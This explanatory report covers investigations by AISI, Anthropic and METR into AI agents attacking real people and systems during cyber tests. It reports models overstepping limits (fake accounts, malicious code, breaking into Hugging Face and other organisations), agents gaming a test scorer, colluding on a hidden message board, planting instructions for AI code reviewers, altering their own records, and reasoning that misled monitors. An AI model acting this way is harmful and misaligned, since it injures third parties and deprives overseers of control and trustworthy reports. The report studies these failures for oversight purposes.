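AISI worked with Anthropic throughout the later study. They agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group could see versions with sensitive information removed. The two teams shared and discussed their findings, and each published its own analysis on 23 October.

An investigator would normally be wary of working this closely with the company whose model caused the incident. It helped here that the two sides had partly opposing interests, since AISI would look better if the model was mostly at fault and Anthropic would look better if the test was. Near the start of its analysis, Anthropic says that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was AISI's standard practice at the time.

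They also disagreed about how to interpret an important result. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations, which could mean that Anthropic had trained them better or that they were better at recognising a test. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently attribute the decline to better alignment. AISI published this conclusion even though it was unwelcome to Anthropic.

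The arrangement was weaker where the two organisations had the same interest. Anthropic had allowed AISI to switch off the safeguards, and AISI had combined that with open internet access, so neither had much to gain from asking whether anyone should have approved such a test. OpenAI was in the same position, although its model had a much smaller part in the incident.

AISI also depended on access that it didn't control. In September, while AISI was still studying the incident, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. By 11 October the administration had reversed the decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits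 Times, 2026).

Nothing suggests that the request was a response to the incident, and a US official described it as normal policy for new models. AISI eventually included Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models affected, in its October study. If the request had stayed in force, AISI might have had to compare Mythos 5 with fewer new models or with less access to them.

### The outside review

In its August report, AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review of the incident, and that they were still deciding what the review would cover. AISI did not explain why it wanted one, but the likely reason is that it could not credibly be the only judge of its own test. METR was a sensible choice because it was doing similar work elsewhere. On 26 August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the OpenAI agents that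 hacked Hugging Face.

METR does not appear to have published its review of AISI by early December, four months after the review was announced. In October, AISI's researchers wrote that they were sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with METR, so the work was still under way then. Neither organisation seems to have explained the delay. There may be a good reason, such as protecting the people the agents targeted. But for now, the public has only AISI's account of its own mistakes and an analysis by a company that had an interest in the outcome.

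The review's value will depend on what METR can see. With the transcripts, METR can check whether AISI counted the unsanctioned actions correctly and described them fairly. To learn why AISI left internet access open, METR would also need AISI's risk assessments, its internal messages about the earlier warnings, and interviews with the staff who designed and approved the test. AISI hasn't said whether "relevant access" includes any of these, and METR has no power to demand them.

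## The UK institute's experiments on why Mythos 5 attacked real people

During the July attack on a software project, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". AISI ran experiments to find out whether it attacked them because it took them for characters in the exercise or would have attacked them anyway, and published the results in October. If the mistake caused the attack, clearer information about who they were might have prevented it. Otherwise, the problem is harder to fix.

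In their study, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI focused on one person, the project's maintainer. They wanted to know how consistently Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated, whether the evidence justified those statements, and how the statements related to its decision to attack.

### Restarting the run from an edited summary

An AI agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software periodically condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from there. AISI had used this process, called compaction, in the original test. Compaction gives an investigator a convenient place to intervene because the summary is the agent's main record of what it has done and learned.

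The researchers cut off the incident transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, and summarised the run up to that point. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then inserted up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In three of these edits, they wrote that an account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack wouldn't help the model reach the protected data it was looking for.

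The researchers used the edited summaries in two ways. In some runs, Mythos 5 continued the task for up to 50 turns. It could issue commands as before, but another AI model made up realistic results for them, and nothing reached the internet. In other runs, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions, such as whether attacking would harm a real person. For the continued task, they ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16, which made 225 runs for each of the ten models they tested.

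### What the edits changed

After about four of the edits, on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every sample.

"Continued the attack" includes runs in which the model only prepared a harmful action, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code every time. But models that stopped usually didn't undo what they had already done to the maintainer.

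The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, which also told the model to reverse its earlier actions. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers found this concerning, though they noted that such a rule would often appear in the instructions at the start of a task rather than in a summary.

The other 22 samples matter because they show that a direct ban stopped most of the attacks, whereas facts about the maintainer had made no visible difference. AISI hadn't told its agents in July to leave outsiders alone, so this result is evidence about the test as well as the model. A sentence or two in the original instructions might have prevented the worst of the incident.

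The edited summary still contained the model's own ranked list of next steps, including the plan to submit malicious code. The edits contradicted that plan but didn't remove it, so the model might have carried on partly because it was following its own notes. Deleting the plan in some runs would have shown how much the plan affected the model's behavior.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that real people would be harmed. The six included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as well as several of Anthropic's Claude models. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

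### The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated

When Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was simulated, it usually gave reasons. The researchers listed 15 types of justification they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared.

The most common reason, at 90%, was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the project, but a human programmer who uses the assistant would have the same file. In 12% of answers, Mythos 5 cited dates in 2026 as evidence that the world was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

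Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model tested, and all those the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers also asked the model about the maintainer after every turn of 25 runs that had all 16 edits. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid justifications.

New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. The researchers had another model assess what Mythos 5 had seen in those runs. In 18 of the 25, the evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, and it favoured a link in only one.

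### Whether this was motivated reasoning

People engage in motivated reasoning when they argue towards the conclusion they want. Järviniemi and colleagues use the term for reasoning in which the model wrongly concludes that its way of completing its task is safe and acceptable. They think the "motivation" is probably a tendency to complete assigned tasks, but acknowledge that this is hard to analyse.

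Their case rests largely on the errors being one-sided. They also point out that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain them. The number of bad reasons also grew during an attack, which fits the same account.

Some of the one-sidedness may come from the method. The maintainer was a real person, and clearly invalid arguments are harder to find for a true conclusion than for a false one. The increase over time is stronger evidence, because the maintainer was real throughout.

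AISI also had a stake in this judgement, because if Mythos 5 had good reasons to think the maintainer was part of the exercise, AISI's test was misleading. Two of the arguments that AISI rejected were that the exercise must have a solution (34%) and that the other routes looked blocked (26%). The researchers called these circular because they assume that the attack on the project was part of the exercise. The criticism is fair, but one route looked blocked because AISI had mistakenly put it off limits in its instructions.

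The 16 edits were about the maintainer and the internet and did not correct this mistake, so the experiments can't show whether Mythos 5 would have left the maintainer alone if there had been a permitted way to finish. There is some reason to doubt that it would have, because XenoSpectrum reported that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway in 7 of its 10 runs with the faulty instructions.

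Motivated reasoning also can't explain every attack. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The rest contained none, which looks more like carelessness than a biased argument.

### The same kind of attack in 100 other scenarios

Because a replay shows how a model behaves in only one situation, AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failures. In one, the agent had to read a file on a server that handles firmware updates, and the summary described more than 19 hours of unsuccessful attempts.

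AISI used an automated testing tool called Petri, in which one AI model simulates the environment for another. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simulating model, usually Opus 5, could go back to an earlier point and try again, for example when the tested model noticed a mistake in the simulation. The researchers recorded how far each model went, from looking into an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to them. The table shows how often the models reached the last stage.

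| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
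| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The reasons in the last column matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, such as the difficulty an agent has in opening an account. A more skilled model with the same attitude might get past them, which may be why OpenAI's later models attacked more often than GPT-5.5. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs.

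The study shows that the July attack wasn't a one-off, which an investigator could not have established from the incident transcript alone. Its percentages don't measure how often the models would attack strangers in ordinary use. Every scenario was a hacking challenge that had gone badly, and AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

### When the model recognises the simulation

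All of these experiments use simulations, and a model may notice that it is in one. It may then attack because it assumes nobody will get hurt, which would make the test overstate the danger. If it instead realises that the test is about its own conduct, it may behave well for that reason, and the test will understate the danger.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs in the wider study that the results of its commands were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main replay analysis. This also makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret, although the attacks were outside the scope of its task even within the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements in 24% of its runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%.

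In 9% of the replays, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated, so simulation awareness seems to be a minor problem for this model. But replay experiments may become less useful as models get better at recognising them. If GPT-6 Astra caused an incident, AISI could replay the transcript but would struggle to interpret the results. The researchers are working on more realistic simulations.

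Newer Claude models had lower attack rates than Mythos 5, but AISI would not attribute this to better alignment because the newer models may have recognised that their conduct was being tested. They considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

A model's claim to be in a simulation is also weak evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal traffic, where the work was real. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

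Such statements can also mislead automated monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed another Mythos 5 incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### What AISI could not see

AISI had the full chain of thought for all the models it analysed. When its researchers ran replays with only the kind of summary that outside users often get, 15% to 45% of transcripts contained text refusing to continue. They think the refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An investigator with only the summaries might have concluded that the tested model had objected to the attack. The original incident transcript also contained a refusal of this kind.

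AISI's two main explanations both depend on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but AISI didn't have detailed information about that training. One is that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. The other is that alignment training taught Mythos 5 to answer questions about harm correctly but had less effect on what it does during long, difficult tasks.

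The researchers put the role of training outside the scope of their study because assessing it would require details of how the model was trained. They described their evidence for that role as relatively indirect and recommended further work by people with access to the training details. It isn't clear whether AISI asked Anthropic for those details.

This seriously limits an investigation meant to prevent a repeat. AISI showed that more information about the maintainer didn't stop the attack and that a direct ban usually did, which helps anyone who writes instructions for an agent. But to keep the next model from developing the tendency, a developer would need to know what in the training produced it. AISI also published no experiments on the model's activations, which might have provided a check on the model's written reasoning.

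### Anthropic's analysis of the same attack

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, and its verdict was "a serious failure of alignment" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). Anthropic also replayed the main attack without internet access, starting from several points in the transcript, while AISI's main experiment started from one.

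The replay's starting point made a large difference. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that a kind of "momentum" kept it going.

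AISI's finding that 16 edits had no effect on the attacks probably differs from the fall to 13% because AISI's replays began later. By then, Mythos 5 already had a working GitHub account and had posted a false bug report with hidden instructions for AI assistants. AISI's result therefore resembles Anthropic's result for attacks already in progress.

The type of edit also differed. AISI changed the facts in the model's notes, whereas Anthropic's early edit put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning. A model may be more likely to act on a concern it seems to have raised itself. Adding AISI's facts at Anthropic's early starting point would help show whether the timing or the type of edit mattered more.

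Momentum and motivated reasoning can occur together. A model that has spent hours on an attack might make worse and worse excuses for continuing, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's experiments. But the two explanations have slightly different practical implications. If momentum is the main problem, a developer should make the model consider possible harm before it commits to a plan, because later warnings will have little effect.

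Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer Claude models attacked less. In Anthropic's replays, the newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. The two organisations differed on the cause. Anthropic is better placed to settle that question because it knows what it changed in training between the models.

Anthropic was fairly critical of its own model, saying it had not seen Mythos 5's kind of deception of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. But it considered the model's departure from its task somewhat less severe than in an earlier case, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first and AISI's faulty instructions had made it very difficult to succeed with them. It also said that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Both points are relevant, and they also shift some attention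 from the model to the test.

Anthropic also looked more closely at the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had affected outsiders. In five of them, the model anticipated that an AI system would review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer, XenoSpectrum reported. The model also published a fake payment confirmation page to spread malware. AISI's study focused on the worst run and used the 100 scenarios for breadth, so Anthropic's review covers real events that AISI's experiments left out.

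### Shared transcripts and shared tools

AISI based all its published results on the unredacted transcripts, which only the small group at each organisation could read.

AISI published a redacted summary, with placeholders for names, addresses and other sensitive details. It also published the text of the edits and the instructions it gave the models. Other researchers can therefore judge whether an edit made clear that the maintainer was a real person, but they can't repeat the replay exactly. The redactions are reasonable, since the transcript contains details about people who never agreed to take part.

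Although AISI and Anthropic published their analyses separately, the two were not fully independent, because they relied on similar tools. AISI adapted Petri, a tool that Anthropic published in 2025, for its simulations. It used Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to simulate the environment and classify the results. Anthropic also used a Claude model to simulate the results of commands, and it acknowledged that it couldn't check all its automated classifications by hand.

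If Claude models tend to misjudge this kind of behaviour, both analyses could contain the same error. Opus 5 gave some of the invalid justifications that AISI then used it to detect. There is no sign that this favoured Anthropic, whose model had the worst results. AISI could check for such errors by having people, or another company's model, classify a sample of the same transcripts.

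## The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that went to a private investigator

In the second half of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Both companies asked METR, a private nonprofit, to investigate. METR has no legal powers, so it could see only what each company agreed to show it.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

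OpenAI's incident began in a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. The people who built the test estimate that for 30% to 40% of the targets, the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another through an internal service that supplies software packages and used it as a message board. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

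Most of the attacking agents hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They thought it would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so a cheat the agents had worked out within hours would probably have been enough. Agents often wrote in their chain of thought that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

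About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

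### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 26 May, agents in a training run got onto the internet through the same package service. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. OpenAI's responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

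OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time how significant the agents' communication was. An investigator would want to know why, since the people who saw the message board in June had most of the facts they needed. Either the information didn't reach the right managers, or it reached them in a form that made it look harmless. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents.

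### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed to an investigation on 29 July, eight days after the public disclosure. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigation was originally planned for two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, for two days each time. They published their report on 26 August.

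The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out in a private draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

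The investigators then tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This technique is useful for investigators who can't search a developer's systems directly, because they can compare two records instead of trusting the company's description of one.

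Some of the agents had also altered parts of their own records, though METR found only small and obvious changes.

METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had put the datasets together. But it could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken out of its test environment, but it prevented METR from running replay experiments to test whether a clearer instruction would have stopped the agents.

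### An analysis by one of the suspects

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so three people could not have read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

METR disclosed problems with relying on analysis agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them by hand. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. In another case, an analysis agent described another agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

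METR argued that an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI help, which seems right. A model from another company could have checked the analysis, although OpenAI might have objected to sharing its confidential transcripts with a competitor. More time would also have helped. METR's counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than its descriptions of why agents acted as they did, because the descriptions depended more on the analysis agents' judgement.

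### What OpenAI left out of the inquiry

OpenAI set the dates of the inquiry, from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model gained administrator access to the package service on the first date, and that the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. These dates left out the message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

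The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. METR answered that it partly had, because impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat. But nobody added a question about whether OpenAI's staff had contributed.

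METR therefore did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The on-call decision of 27 June fell within the dates METR's investigation covered, but the investigation did not address whether it was a good decision. METR also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings.

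OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR was allowed to tell readers about important redactions, and it stated at the top of the report that it had noted all of them.

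OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. Readers can't tell from the final text whether a sentence used to be harsher, so this kind of influence is harder to judge than a visible redaction.

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used an estimated $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. The credits paid for the analysis, not METR's staff, so they are less worrying than a fee of the same size. But they show how much an outside inquiry can depend on the company under investigation. OpenAI also had to raise usage limits and switch off some cyber safeguards before METR could analyse the transcripts properly.

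### Criticism of METR and its defence

METR needed good relations with companies and worried that a bad experience might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but it stood by the report's conclusions.

METR had made a similar admission about its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It acknowledged that its relationships with companies had influenced the project's design, including the offer of a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without METR saying so.

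The blogger SE Gyges thinks these ties disqualify METR. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside AI companies and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that if METR staff followed the same rules as financial auditors, they might have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

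Gyges's argument about authority concerned Anthropic, but it applies equally to the OpenAI inquiry. OpenAI could have ended the inquiry after the first two days, with 285 transcripts, and METR could have done little except complain.

METR's defence is largely practical. It had no law it could invoke to make OpenAI let it in, and a report with declared limits is more useful than no report. METR also thinks it is very valuable to involve independent researchers early, and it praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data on request. METR does not seem to have softened its main findings about the models. The report contains plenty that is bad for OpenAI, including the finding that over 90% of the agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack.

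The critics have a stronger case about the choice of questions. An investigator that didn't need to be invited back would probably have insisted on asking about the June alert, or would at least have been freer to refuse an inquiry that left it out. METR's admission covers the drafting and editing, but the terms it accepted at the start probably affected the result more.

### What governments did

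The FBI knew about the break-in early because Hugging Face had reported it. A coalition letter later called for a federal investigation, and there were congressional inquiries, but no federal findings on the causes appear to be public. In Britain, the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister in September.

No investigative role for CAISI or AISI is on record. OpenAI said it had outside help from METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike. METR has links to both governments' testing bodies: it says it partners with AISI and belongs to a NIST consortium on AI safety. The institutes may have learned something from the case informally, but as far as the public record shows, neither has published an analysis of it.

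The timing was bad for both institutes. That summer CAISI lost its director and could not publish its assessments. AISI discovered its own incident the day before METR reached its agreement with OpenAI.

The US government has since encouraged private scrutiny. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). An evaluator already inside a company could be useful after an incident. But the pledge, as Anthropic describes it, covers assessing companies and doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for finding out why an incident happened.

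### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published its own report on 30 July. The company said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later found a fourth.

All four incidents happened in cyber tests built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The table shows what the models did.

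| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
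| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations before its July report, and neither had noticed the activity, according to the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own systems, so OpenAI's incident might well have become public anyway. Anthropic's incidents became public because the company looked for them and disclosed what it found. An investigation body that waited for victims to report would have missed at least some of Anthropic's incidents.

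### The search that missed an incident

Anthropic had used AI agents to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but the agents missed one set. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. METR's inquiry led to this discovery before METR had published anything, because preparing evidence for an outsider made Anthropic check its own work.

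Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the method works. It could still have missed an incident that looked different from those four, and the reviewer was a Claude model judging other Claude models. An outside investigator could test the search by planting altered transcripts containing known incidents among the 481 million and counting how many it finds.

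No outside body could have run this search without Anthropic's help. The search was also far larger than anything AISI has publicly handled. But an institute might not need to repeat the whole search. It could check a random sample and examine how Anthropic chose what to scan, which is where the first search went wrong.

### A withdrawn explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It reasoned that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their chains of thought. On this account, the main fault was the open internet connection.

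Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. It admitted that Claude's statements about its own beliefs were not enough to justify such strong claims about them. Anthropic had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

One experiment especially undermined the original account, because it showed that Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet but rarely did so during the PyPI attack. Researchers showed each output the model had received during the attack, without the surrounding context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

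The researchers also paused the transcript at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Its answers acknowledged this possibility 13% of the time under normal conditions and 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. The difference suggests that the model's answers depended partly on the expected audience.

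Anthropic went further than AISI by examining the models' activations. This gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed. Anthropic placed more trust in the chain of thought and the follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience with them.

The new explanation was that the models showed biased reasoning, much like the motivated reasoning AISI later described in Mythos 5, and pursued their tasks recklessly. The models differed, though. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

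The first explanation suited Anthropic, because a configuration error is easier to fix than a fault in a model. There is no sign that the company was dishonest. It corrected itself publicly and released the full PyPI transcript so others could check its analysis. But a government official who read only the July report would have drawn the wrong lesson, and for several weeks there was no outside account to compare it with.

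### The search for a cause in training

The Decoder reported that in late July METR had called for independent researchers to lead full investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. METR thought these investigations should find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. It saw the Hugging Face attack as part of a wider problem, because its earlier report had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

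The OpenAI inquiry did not examine training. Anthropic studied its models' training, going back to the Claude 4 series, to find the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples of such reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. The reasoning did not become more common as training went on, although it should have if the rewards had been teaching it.

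Anthropic could not identify a single cause, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain why its newer models do better. The finding is useful to developers even without a full explanation, but it does not show why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models.

Anthropic could not say where the behaviour came from, even with complete access to its training records and the people who designed the training. An outside investigator with the same access might do no better, but could check whether the company had looked in the right places and might be more willing to consider causes that would be expensive to fix. Anthropic's hypothesis that its updated training has already improved matters may be correct, but it is also convenient for the company.

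### Wider terms for METR at Anthropic

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR to investigate all four incidents. The table compares METR's July proposal with the OpenAI inquiry and with Anthropic's summary of the agreement.

| What METR wanted in general | At OpenAI | Anthropic's summary of its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| To run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not mentioned |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, almost all from 7 July or later | Wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
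| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Searches of training data | Outside the scope | Not mentioned |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which the two sides can extend |

Access to transcripts from other periods would let METR look for similar behaviour that Anthropic had not classed as an incident. The permission for staff to discuss confidential matters could be just as important, since an engineer who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less.

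METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents by early December. Until it does, the better terms are only a promise, and Anthropic's account remains the main source on what happened.

METR's other work for Anthropic gives some idea of how much such terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

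By then Anthropic had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's for a separate programme of risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR staff began working inside the company, and Anthropic gave up the right to veto their reports. It can still demand redactions of some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted.

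Anthropic soon used that right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that important evidence was missing.

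That is much better than working under a veto. But the example suggests that investigators should expect more redactions as they get deeper access, because they will see more secrets. Those redactions could make an incident inquiry much less useful. Readers might accept METR's word about the pace of research, but another developer that wanted to avoid a similar accident would need the details.

### The dismissal of METR's contact at OpenAI

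On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the competing accounts.

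OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. Korbak said OpenAI gave a different reason in conversation, which was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. According to Korbak, the company never put that reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. By Wang's account, the company had granted that access for recruiting work and failed to remove it when Wang asked.

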